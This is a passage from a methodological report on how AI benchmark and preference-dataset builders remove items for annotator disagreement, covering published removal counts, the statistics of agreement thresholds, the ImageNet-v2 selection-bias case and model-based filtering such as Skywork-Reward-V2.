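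### Datasets that report their removals

*OmniVCBench* reports one of the clearest published counts. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in cell biology reviewed 7,923 candidate questions without seeing one another's judgments. All three approved 6,077, all three rejected 1,303, and they split on 543. The benchmark dropped both the rejected and the split questions, a total of 1,846, or 23.3% of the candidates. The split questions were 6.9% of the candidates. A reader who saw only the total could easily have attributed every removal to disagreement.

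*UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Urdu, also separates the causes of removal. The team removed 3,106 of 17,565 questions, including 1,611 on which annotators had chosen different answers. Many of the others had scanning errors or malformed answer options. The disputed questions make up 51.9% of the removals but only 9.2% of the pool, so a percentage can mislead when its denominator isn't given. Exam questions normally have an agreed answer, so most of these disputes probably concern difficult or mislabelled items, not contested ones.

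An item can fail several checks at once. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a benchmark of geometry problems with diagrams. Two of the paper's authors checked each candidate by hand and recorded the first criterion it failed. Only 56.0% passed, and nearly all the failures were for invalid or poorly drawn diagrams. Recording only the first failure makes the category counts add up to the total number of rejected problems, but a problem with both a poor diagram and a disputed answer counts only as a poor diagram.

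In *LG-Bench*, a committee of models removed 2,653 of 13,250 questions for faults such as shallowness or a lack of clear evidence in the source text. Human experts then removed another 397, which the paper sorts by type of error. The experts made only 13% of the removals, and it is impossible to tell from their votes how many of the other 87% they would have disputed.

#### Preference data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators to compare two responses to each prompt. The scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, to discourage annotators from staying neutral. For each pair, the team kept the three most similar ratings and rounded their average to a whole number. It then removed the 10% of pairs on which those three ratings differed by more than two points and the 22% whose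 average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. The 22% appears to be a share of the pairs that passed the first filter, so the two filters together removed about 30%.

Together, the two filters keep exactly the pairs on which all three annotators preferred the same response. Three ratings on the same side of the scale can't differ by more than two points or average to zero, so neither filter removes these pairs. If the annotators preferred different responses, their ratings either differ by at least three points or are all −1 and 1, which average to roughly zero, so one filter or the other removes the pair. Some of the removed pairs are probably near ties, since annotators who saw no real difference still had to choose a side.

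The chart should count the votes that builders discard from the pairs they keep, as well as the pairs they remove. Suppose five annotators rate a pair −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps the three most similar ratings, 1, 2 and 2, and discards the two that strongly favored the first response, so the pair enters the dataset as a win for the second. A chart that counts only pairs would not show this loss.

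Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.489 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 after the team selected similar ratings and removed the widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 after it removed the zeros. Selecting similar ratings would raise kappa even if the annotators had rated at random, yet the team took the final figure as a sign of reliable data. In October 2024, a reward model trained on the data ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, a leading test of reward models, and that ranking is better evidence for the filters.

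*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote criteria for judging the responses, and three annotators then marked the better response under each criterion or called a tie. The team discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria, "followed by 15% with conflicting preferences", which left 3,725. The total removed is 38% if both percentages refer to the original pool, or about 35% if the 15% refers to the items left after the first step.

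The written criteria make this disagreement filter easier to defend than most. People may disagree about which of two pictures is better but agree about which has more realistic shadows. If they still disagree when given a criterion, the criterion may be vague or someone may have made a mistake.

#### Safety data

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuardTest, a test for tools that detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Three annotators labelled 1,725 prompt-response pairs on all three questions, and the team removed items on which no two annotators gave the same label. Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", so this rule removed only items that received one of each, and kept those with two yeses and a no. Most ordinary disagreement therefore remains in the test, although the majority label doesn't show it.

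Readers can't work out from the published totals how many items the team removed. Three labels for each of 1,725 pairs would make 5,175 labelled items, but the paper reports 5,299 items in the finished test.

*Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4.7% of the items for MMSafeAware, a safety benchmark that combines images and text, were discarded. In one part of the benchmark, the image and the text each had to be harmless alone but unsafe together. Three annotators judged the image, the text and the combination, and the team discarded pairs whose majority judgments did not fit this design. A pair could stay after a two-to-one vote or be discarded after a unanimous one, so the 4.7% measures how often items failed to fit the design, not how often annotators disagreed.

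### How much do builders remove?

The table also includes two datasets from earlier in the report. BenchPreS tests whether assistants ignore a user's style preferences when they should, and MoralChoice keeps its ambiguous scenarios.

| Dataset | Rule | Share removed | Removed for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniVCBench* | All three annotators approve | 23.3% | 6.9% |
| *UrduMMLU* | Annotators choose the same answer, and the item has no defects | 17.7% | 9.2% |
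| HelpSteer2-Preference | The three most similar ratings favour the same response | About 30% | About 30% |
| Omni-Reward | Valid criterion and no conflicting preferences | 35% or 38% | 15%, denominator unclear |
| BenchPreS | All three annotators agree | 5.7% at the last filter | 5.7% |
| *LG-Bench* | Model committee, then expert review | 23.0% | No separate count |
| *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* | Manual checks by two authors | 44.0% | No separate count |
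| MMSafeAware | Majority judgments fit the design | 4.7% | No separate count |
| WildGuardTest | At least two of three labels match | Unclear | Unclear |
| ETHICS | Agreement rules that vary by task | Unknown | Unknown |
| MoralChoice | Separates scenarios by ambiguity | Keeps 680 high-ambiguity scenarios beside 687 low-ambiguity ones | Does not apply |

Averaging the last column would not give the share of disagreement that the field throws away, because the rules for removing cases differ too much. HelpSteer2-Preference lost about 30% of its pairs because the three most similar ratings had to favour the same response. A two-out-of-three rule would have removed none, because three people choosing between two responses always produce a majority.

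The pools that reached the final filter also differed. *BenchPreS* dropped some situations before applying its final filter, and *OmniVCBench* used a keyword filter to cut 1.5 million figures and captions to fewer than 99,000 before generating questions from them. Such earlier steps can change how much disagreement remains for the last filter to find. Subject matter also affects the result, since people have more reason to disagree about a good reply than about an exam answer. The datasets in the table are not a random sample, since most were included because their builders published counts.

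A fair comparison would need the raw votes from several datasets, so that an analyst could apply the same rule to all of them.

### How often papers disclose filtering

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the data. Only 46 of the 298 mentioned filtering. Of those, 29 filtered by agreement between annotators, 16 filtered after manual inspection, and 11 removed work that annotators had done improbably fast. Some used more than one method.

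These figures show how often papers report filtering, but builders may filter much more often. In the other 252 papers, the builders may have kept everything or not mentioned what they removed. For 46% of the labelling datasets, the papers also did not clearly explain how the builders combined several annotators' labels into one. The survey used a list of datasets from November 2022 that favoured popular ones from leading conferences, and Klie and colleagues regard their results as optimistic. A single expert classified the papers, but checked the classifications several times.

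Klie and colleagues accept that some items are too ambiguous to keep, but they recommend finding out why annotators disagree before filtering. They prefer that builders improve the instructions to cover awkward cases, and they suggest publishing each annotator's labels alongside the final ones.

AI companies have filtered preference data much as in the academic cases. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model only on pairs in which annotators had rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. A weak preference can mean that two responses are almost the same or that each is good in a different way, and this rule removes both kinds of pair.

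Full records of such data remain rare, and Lambert describes some of the practical obstacles. Data vendors' standard contracts often prohibit buyers from publishing what they bought. Buyers also expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, so removal can begin before a developer has assembled a dataset. The largest recent releases of human preference data for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series, so the account of HelpSteer2-Preference is unusual as well as useful.

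### A reporting form

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) records its exclusions in detail. The team tested whether LLM judges notice when an AI-written medical note omits something from the consultation. They made flawed notes by deleting a fact from a complete note, and a panel of models checked each result. The panel rejected 92 of 277 attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The team logged every edit and excluded the rejected notes instead of repairing them.

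Fox and colleagues found a selection effect in their own benchmark because they counted different types of deletion separately. The panel accepted 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact (56%), but 114 of 151 attempts that deliberately left a trace (75%). Complete omissions are hard to construct because medical notes contain repeated information. The team concludes that a benchmark made only of complete omissions would misrepresent the problem.

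The same record shows why a form must state what it counts. The team also needed a list of the important facts in each recorded consultation, and its first method failed to produce a usable list for 19 of 57. Corrections reduced the failures to 11. The team then deleted certain disputed entries instead of rejecting whole lists, which reduced the failures to four but removed nine entries. A chart that counted only lists would show the seven recovered lists but omit the nine deleted entries, which the published record includes.

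Fox and colleagues also kept all 93 of the 613 facts that two models graded differently for medical importance. They used the lower grade for each and flagged the disagreement, so other researchers can analyse those facts separately or leave them out.

In an invented dataset of everyday moral questions, three annotators answer each question "wrong" or "not wrong". A form based on these practices might look like this:

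| Stage | Rule | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | Questions submitted by volunteers | – | 5,000 |
| Deduplicated | Same situation and same reasons | 400 | 4,600 |
| Labelled | Three votes received | 100 | 4,500 |
| Removed as unclear | Two annotators say that essential facts are missing | 300 | 4,200 |
| Removed for disagreement | Votes not unanimous | 1,050 | 3,150 |
| Removed for balance | Random removal of "not wrong" questions | 150 | 3,000 |
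| Released | | | 3,000 |

The form also needs some entries that don't fit in the chart:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Votes before the disagreement filter | 3,150 questions at 3–0 and 1,050 at 2–1 |
| Agreement between two annotators, before and after that filter | 83.3% and 100% |
| Items that failed more than one rule | 200 unclear questions also split the panel |
| Votes discarded from items that were kept | None |
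| Items edited instead of removed | 60, with both versions saved |
| Access to the discard pile | Votes and reasons public, texts on request |

Questions that failed more than one rule have their own entry because the order of the filters changes the counts. If the disagreement filter had run first, it would have removed those 200 questions too, for a total of 1,250 instead of 1,050. The same 3,000 questions could still have been released, but more of the removals would have been attributed to disagreement.

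Builders should keep one row for every candidate item as well as the totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a similar practice for benchmark results. It argues that evaluators already generate each item's content, the test conditions, and every model response and score, but routinely discard these details once they have an overall result. The paper presents OpenEval to show that publishing these details is feasible. OpenEval is a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items, in a common format that stores the original item separately from the version the model received.

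Records of model responses normally begin with the finished benchmark, so a record of exclusions has to start earlier. Each row would hold an item's identifier, its original and edited text, every annotator's vote, the stage at which it was removed, and every rule it failed. An outsider could then recalculate the chart under a different rule, such as a two-thirds majority, and see which removed items would be kept.

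People usually object to publishing test items because developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, which would inflate later scores. The same objection applies to discarded items if anyone plans to test models on them. Builders can reduce the risk by publishing the identifiers, votes and reasons while giving the texts only to auditors.

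## What an agreement threshold keeps and what it removes

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that model evaluation datasets often have only three to five votes per item. With so few votes, an agreement threshold can keep a question that would divide a larger group because five people happened to agree on it, and can remove a question that nobody disputes because one person misclicked.

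### The chance of passing

Suppose an item has two possible answers, A and B, and let p be the share of all suitable annotators who would choose A. If the builders draw a panel of n annotators at random, the chance that exactly j of them choose A is

P(j) = C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The item passes a threshold of k out of n if at least k people choose A or at least k choose B. Under the rule "at least 4 of 5 agree", which the ETHICS team applied to several of its tasks, an item passes with 5, 4, 1 or 0 votes for A:

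P(pass) = [p^5 + 5p^4(1 − p)] + [(1 − p)^5 + 5p(1 − p)^4]

The first bracket is the chance that the item passes with label A, and the second is the chance that it passes with label B.

| Share who would choose A (p) | Passes as A | Passes as B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | under 0.01% | 97.7% |
| 0.8 | 73.7% | 0.7% | 74.4% |
| 0.6 | 33.7% | 8.7% | 42.4% |
| 0.5 | 18.75% | 18.75% | 37.5% |

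The top row supports the rule. If everyone agrees on an item but each person misclicks 5% of the time, the item behaves as if p were 0.95 and survives about 98% of the time. In the lower rows, the rule removes most of the contested items but lets many through. When p is 0.6, about one in five of the items that pass are labeled with the minority's answer. When p is 0.5, the label is random, but the votes behind it are 4–1 or 5–0 and look like a consensus.

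Suppose again that a pool of 1,000 items has 700 clear ones at p = 0.95 and 300 contested ones at p = 0.6. On average, the rule keeps 684 clear items and 127 contested ones, of which 26 have the minority's answer. It discards 173 contested items and 16 clear ones. This cuts the contested share from 30% to 16%, but an individual item's votes can't show whether it is one of the contested items that remain.

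The votes on those 127 items also overstate agreement. The panels that let them through agreed with the recorded label 84% of the time, but a new annotator would agree only 56% of the time. This is regression to the mean. When people select cases for an extreme reading, that reading is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next reading. Across the whole retained set, agreement would fall from 94% among the original voters to 89% among new ones on the same items.

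### Panels of 3, 5 and 20

A bigger panel makes fewer of these mistakes but costs more. The table applies an 80% requirement to three panel sizes, using the same pool. With three annotators, only a unanimous vote reaches 80%.

| | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for 1,000 items | 3,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of passing at p = 0.95 | 85.8% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Chance of passing at p = 0.8 | 52.0% | 74.4% | 63.0% |
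| Chance of passing at p = 0.6 | 28.0% | 42.4% | 5.1% |
| Chance of passing at p = 0.5 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| Clear items lost, out of 700 | 100 | 16 | 2 |
| Contested items kept, out of 300 | 84 | 127 | 15 |
| Standard error of the vote share at p = 0.6 | 28 points | 22 points | 11 points |

Collecting three votes per item takes little work, but the rule then discards a seventh of the clear items. With five votes, it keeps most of those but also admits more contested items. With twenty, it separates clear items from contested ones well and almost never gives a 60–40 item the minority's label.

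That accuracy doesn't help someone who wants the hard cases represented, because the panel of 20 removes 285 of the 300 contested items. A larger panel sorts items more accurately, but it is just as selective. It does let the builders learn roughly how divided people are on each item, so they could keep every item and publish the vote shares.

Small panels also disagree about what to discard. If two separate panels of five judged every item in this pool, both would remove only 36% of the items that either removed. With panels of 20, the overlap would be 89%. The overlap would be lower in real pools, since they contain items close to the threshold, and even 20 votes do little to determine which side of it those items fall on.

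Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied the same issue in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, using a model's attempts at maths problems instead of human votes. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts, then estimated how much the hard problems found by two evaluations of the same model would overlap. The estimated overlap was 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16, and they projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem. The binomial arithmetic also applies to human panels, but these figures don't, because they depend on how many problems lie near the cutoff.

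They also compared two ways of using 128 attempts per problem. Counting all of them together gave an overlap of 0.88. Splitting them into four blocks of 32, and requiring a problem to qualify in every block, gave 0.79. A team with ten votes per item would probably do better to count them together than to run two rounds of five with a threshold after each.

More votes per item usually mean fewer items. 3,000 votes cover 1,000 items with panels of three, but only 150 with panels of 20. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) used simulations fitted to real datasets, including the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, to study how much data it takes to show reliably that one model matches people's answers better than another. For many common measures, five to ten responses per item were too few, and the same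 total number of responses could give more reproducible results when spread over fewer items, with as many as 100 responses each.

The best split between more items and more votes per item depends on what the votes are for. Pandita and colleagues resampled real votes, including safety judgments by 123 people on each of 350 chatbot conversations. They compared an ideal model with a copy in which they had randomly altered 30% of the responses. A measure that used the full spread of answers distinguished the two with 1,000 votes, at 100 per conversation. Accuracy against the most popular answer required 5,000 votes, at 40 per conversation. But on a set of social media comments judged for toxicity, accuracy worked best with a single vote per comment. Homan and colleagues also cite earlier work that favours many items with one label each for training data.

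The binomial formula treats votes as independent, but the same annotators usually judge many items, and a strict annotator is strict on all of them. Pandita and colleagues found that tests that ignore this make results look more conclusive than they should. In the safety data, one comparison had a p-value (the usual measure of statistical significance, unrelated to the p above) of 0.019 when they ignored who had cast each vote and 0.045 when they accounted for it.

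### ImageNet-v2

The best-measured case of selection by noisy votes comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". Its builders gathered candidate images from search engines, showed each to several crowd workers, and kept those that a "convincing majority" said contained the named object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who say it matches its label, and it corresponds to p.

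Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to check whether models did as well on new images. They collected candidates from Flickr, which had also supplied ImageNet, and copied the original labeling task. At least ten workers saw each grid of 48 images and ticked those that showed the named object. The team mixed in some original ImageNet images to measure their selection frequencies, meaning the share of workers who ticked each image. They then drew ten new images per class to match the original distribution of frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range.

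Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images. The team also used two stricter selection rules to build two more sets from the same candidates, and checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
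| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the agreement rule moved accuracy by 14 points, as large as the spread among almost all the neural networks the team tested, from the successors of 2012's networks to the best of 2018. This is direct evidence that stricter agreement filters raise scores. It doesn't explain the drop in the first row, where ImageNet's own images averaged 0.71 and the two sets seemed equally easy for people.

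Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that drop to noise in the votes used for matching. Suppose an image from each source gets seven votes out of ten. ImageNet's images had already been selected once, so most had high true frequencies, and seven votes probably understates how often annotators would select the image. The Flickr candidates included many poor matches, so the same count probably overstates it for the Flickr image. Matching the two therefore tends to put an image with a lower true frequency in the new set.

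The team compares this to two piles of coins that look alike. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. After ten flips each, about one fair coin in a thousand has landed heads every time, so its record is identical to a rigged coin's. Telling them apart would take more flips, because the ten used to select the coin all came up heads.

#### The beta model

Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the effect in a simplified model. True selection frequencies in the model follow beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1 and have a shape set by two parameters, α and β. The Flickr candidates follow Beta(α, β), and ImageNet follows Beta(α + 1, β), which gives more weight to higher frequencies. Each image gets n yes-or-no votes. A candidate with k yes votes enters the new set with a probability proportional to the share of ImageNet images with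 k yes votes divided by the share of candidates with k yes votes.

For these curves, that ratio is proportional to (k + α)/(n + α + β). An image with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its chance of entering is proportional to (ns + α)/(n + α + β). The part that contains s favours better images and turns the candidates' curve into ImageNet's. The constant part admits images regardless of quality and leaves the candidates' curve as it was. The new set is therefore a mixture:

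new set = n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr candidates

With α = β = 2, the candidates average 50% and ImageNet averages 60%. Matching on ten votes per image gives a mixture of 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered candidates. The mixture's true average is 57%, but the votes used for matching would still average 60%. With 40 votes per image, the unfiltered share falls to 9%, and it approaches zero only as the number of votes goes to infinity.

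#### Measuring again with 40 annotators

To test the explanation, the team showed each image to 40 new annotators, mixing the two sets in the same grids so that nobody could tell which set an image came from. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNet-v2 images 80.7%, whereas ImageNet-v2 had previously been two points higher.

Both averages were well above the earlier ones, probably because the team screened workers by their record and paid them more. To rule out the new set-up as the cause of the deficit, the team went back to the 2019 votes and repeated the matching with only five votes per candidate, keeping the rest aside. The selected images averaged 0.71 on those five votes, the same as ImageNet, but 0.69 on the votes kept aside. Using five votes per image instead of ten also made the new images harder for models, as the theory predicts, and widened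 the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14.

#### Correcting the accuracy drop

The team then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its true selection frequencies had the same distribution as ImageNet's. The original drop in accuracy averaged 11.7 points across models.

1. They grouped the ImageNet-v2 images by how many of the 40 annotators had selected them and measured the models' accuracy in each group. They then averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of ImageNet. This cut the drop to 5.7 points. It is still too large, because 40 votes are also a noisy measurement and the reweighting repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale.
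2. They estimated the remaining bias with the jackknife, a standard method that leaves out one annotator at a time and looks at how the answer moves. If the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, it equals n − 1 times the average change from leaving one out. A change of less than 0.03 points, multiplied by 39, was enough to bring the drop down to 4.6 points. The bias seemed to shrink slightly more slowly than 1/n, so this correction is probably too small.
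3. They modelled the true frequencies directly. For each set, they found the blend of three beta distributions that best explained the observed vote counts, given binomial noise. They then fitted a smooth curve for accuracy at each true frequency, choosing the curve that reproduced the observed results once they added the same noise. Averaging that curve over ImageNet's estimated distribution left a drop of 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

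By the last estimate, image selection accounted for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The two corrections rest on different assumptions and give similar answers, which makes the estimate more credible. Neither accounts for annotators who are generally strict or lenient, so the true share could be larger. Two groups of workers, years apart, had also approved ImageNet's images, while only one group had approved the new ones, and the team could not correct for this difference.

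Images with more than one valid label may also explain some of the same accuracy drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, report that about 48% of ImageNet-v2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of ImageNet's. When they accepted any valid label, the drop across 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11 points. But the labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects, and some annotators search more thoroughly for additional labels than others. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found several valid labels on 33.3% of them, about twice the earlier 16%. Multiple labels probably explain part of the drop, but less than the gap between 48% and 16% suggests.

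Images with a lower selection frequency are not necessarily harder for people to classify. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets.

### Why fresh votes are needed

Builders who use votes to select items can't also use those votes to describe the selected items. This applies to any agreement figure calculated after filtering, such as the kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, and it complicates comparisons between people and LLM judges on filtered items. The retained votes still contain some information about the missing items, which analysts can try to extract with selection models, but only if they account for the filter.

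Builders can avoid the problem by keeping some votes out of the filter. With ten votes per item, they could filter on five and report agreement from the other five. If they have already used every vote, they can collect new ones for a random sample of the retained set. If the true average agreement with the labels is 89%, one new vote on each of 400 items would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

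A single new vote per item can't show how disagreement is distributed across items. Suppose new annotators agree with 80% of the labels. Every item might divide people 80 to 20, or everyone might accept the same 80% of the labels and reject the rest. Two new votes per item would distinguish these cases, because the two annotators would agree with each other 68% of the time in the first and always in the second. In general, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, k votes per item reveal only the first k moments of the distribution (the average, the spread and so on), however many items there are.

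New votes measure agreement across a set of items more reliably than agreement on any single item. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), when an image has already passed a strict filter, a low score from a new panel is more likely to be an underestimate than a sign of real doubt. If a team then deletes every item with a low new score, it has selected on those votes too, and it needs another round of votes to measure agreement on the remaining items.

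### From images to value judgments

The arithmetic works even when there is no correct answer, so it applies to moral and safety judgments as well as to photographs. But the reasons for caring about p differ between the two. For photographs, a low selection frequency usually means that the picture is confusing or its label is wrong, so a dataset builder who wants correct labels has good reason to prefer high frequencies.

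Even for photographs, agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong, despite the majority rule. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, a nearly identical American species. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah. If most people would make the same mistake, a bigger panel won't correct the label and will only give a more precise estimate of how many people make it.

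No expert can settle whether a guest should lie about a bad meal. On such questions, p, the share of people who would call the act wrong, may be what a dataset should record. Homan and colleagues treat the distribution of answers as the ground truth for subjective items. If 60% of people would call an act wrong, a 4–1 vote that it is wrong overstates the consensus, and removing the item loses the information. If 12 of 20 annotators called it wrong, the estimate would be 60% with a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is rough but better than a 4–1 vote or no record at all.

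Correcting a moral benchmark also requires a different target. Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to resemble ImageNet, a filtered set, because they wanted to compare scores on the two. An auditor who reweighted moral items to resemble a filtered benchmark would reproduce the loss of contested items. The auditor should instead match the candidate pool or, better still, the target population.

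Finally, p depends on who votes and under what conditions. The average selection frequency of ImageNet's images was 71% in one study and 85% in the other, with the same question and nearly the same screen. A builder can reasonably attribute such a gap to careless workers when the items are photographs, and trust the higher figure, but on a moral question a change in recruitment can also bring in people with different values. An item with p = 0.5 might split every community evenly, or two communities might each be unanimous but disagree with each other. In the second case, a panel from either community would pass the item 5–0, but with opposite labels.

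## Filters that use models instead of people

Developers now collect more data than human panels can vote on. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from 40 million preference pairs, while its annotators judged 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, judging each pair once would have taken more than 250 years. Developers therefore use models for much of the filtering, and the effect on contested items depends on the kind of filter.

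| Filter | What it keeps | Likely effect on contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pairs whose preferred response scores clearly higher | Removes many, especially those with a minority label |
| LLM judge | Items that the judge finds clear, or whose label it accepts | Removes them more often than objective items |
| Adversarial filtering | Items that chosen models get wrong | Makes them more common, along with labelling errors |
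| Item selection | Items that separate strong models from weak ones | Removes those on which good models differ |

### Score gaps and judges' verdicts

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses predicts what share of people would prefer the higher-scoring one. If those predictions are accurate, a pair that splits people 60–40 has a gap of about 0.4, and a pair that splits them 95–5 has a gap of about 2.9. A filter that requires a gap of at least 1 is therefore an agreement threshold that uses predicted votes instead of real ones, and it keeps only the pairs on which at least 73% of people are predicted to agree.

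A filter can remove disagreement even if it checks only which response scores higher. Suppose 100 pairs each split people 60–40, and one person labels each pair. About 60 pairs get the majority's answer and 40 get the minority's. A filter based on a reward model that always predicts the majority's answer removes those 40, although no annotator made a mistake. If the builders reverse the 40 labels instead, all 100 pairs record the majority's answer.

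Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with a reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. The team then combined the five datasets into a training mixture called UltraMix, dropping pairs in which the rejected response scored higher than the preferred one, pairs whose preferred response scored poorly, and prompts that an LLM judge rated below "good".

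The first version did poorly on tests of coding and of following instructions. Information-seeking requests made up 28.5% of it, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, the largest source, and reasoning tasks made up 5.8%, compared with 19.0%. The paper elsewhere gives TuluDPO's information-seeking share as 38%, so the drop in those requests may be smaller. The team restored some of the lost material, partly by accepting prompts of "average" quality. The final mixture was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better average results on all eight models tested, which is good evidence for filtering. But the team found the imbalance because it had benchmarks for the affected skills. None of its 14 benchmarks was designed to test contested questions, so a similar loss of contested questions could have gone unnoticed.

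LLM judges also have more trouble with subjective items. Liu and colleagues had LLMs relabel pairs that people had already verified. The LLMs matched 75% of the labels on objective pairs and 63% on subjective ones, so a filter that dropped every mismatch would remove 25% of the objective pairs and 37% of the subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, the match rose to 93% and 84%. The filter would then remove far fewer pairs, but it would remove subjective pairs at more than twice the rate of objective ones (16% against 7%).

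### Skywork-Reward-V2

The 40 million pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% contained text written by models. The first stage of filtering covered about a million pairs. LLMs described each pair's task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good response needed, and how to judge it. Human annotators used these descriptions, search engines and other models to verify a "gold" set.

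In each of eight rounds, the team then trained a reward model and looked for gold pairs that the model misjudged or had low confidence in. For each of these, it retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs. LLMs labelled the retrieved pairs with the help of gold examples.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotation. The team trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the LLM judges. In total, the team kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million, or 35%.

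Contested pairs probably had little influence on the gold set. The LLMs rated 26% of pairs as medium or high in controversy, and the team gave priority to objective pairs with little controversy. If annotators couldn't tell which response was better, the team discarded the pair. Some discarded pairs would have added little to training, such as two replies that both asked the user to clarify a vague question. But the gold model that helped filter the rest of the data would have learned mainly from clear choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences.

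The best of the reward models trained only on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. When the team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. An earlier experiment suggests that this works only if the filter is good. After eight cycles, adding reversed pairs raised the score from 79.0 to 83.0 when human labels had guided the filter, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 when they had not.

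Liu and colleagues call the improvement "purely empirical" and say they did not rigorously check the discarded pool for budget reasons. They warn that the reversed pairs may include noisy or unrepresentative judgments and that not every discarded pair was wrong or useless.

They did have people judge random samples of the kept and reversed pairs, and repeated this with two older reward models as the filter. The paper does not give the sample sizes.

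| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older model based on Llama | 69% | 57% |
| Older model based on Gemma | 72% | 61% |
| Best first-stage model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

The 92% suggests that most of the reversals corrected errors. If people agree with the label on 95% of clear pairs and 60% of contested ones, as in this report's earlier examples, at most about 9% of the reversed pairs were contested, compared with up to 26% of the kept pairs. That could still be more than a million of the 14 million reversed pairs. The result also depends heavily on the filter model. People would have sided with the original label on 43% of the pairs that the older Llama-based model reversed.

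### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering keeps the items that one or more chosen models get wrong, as the ETHICS team did with two small models to build its "Hard Test" set. This makes a benchmark harder and prevents high scores from easy questions, but it also increases the share of contested items. Suppose one person labels each item in the earlier pool, which has 700 clear items (95% of people agree) and 300 contested ones (60% agree). A model that always gives the majority's answer will disagree with the label on about 35 clear items and 120 contested ones. In a benchmark made from those 155 apparent errors, 77% of the items would be contested, and the answer key would give the minority's answer to every item.

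A filter that selects questions every model misses also collects faulty ones. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on multiple-choice questions about wine and reviewed the 97 that all of them missed. Of these, 54 had defects such as a wrong answer key or duplicate options, and Khudov removed another nine as borderline, leaving 34 sound, difficult questions.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found an even lower share of valid hard items in benchmarks used to test reward models. Every generative model in their study missed the same 27 items. By their analysis, 22 had wrong labels and five were subjective, so none was a hard item with a correct label. In one of the subjective items, a user asks how to demolish a garden shed. One reply briefly recommends hiring a professional, and the other refuses on safety grounds but then gives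 advice on permits and protective equipment.

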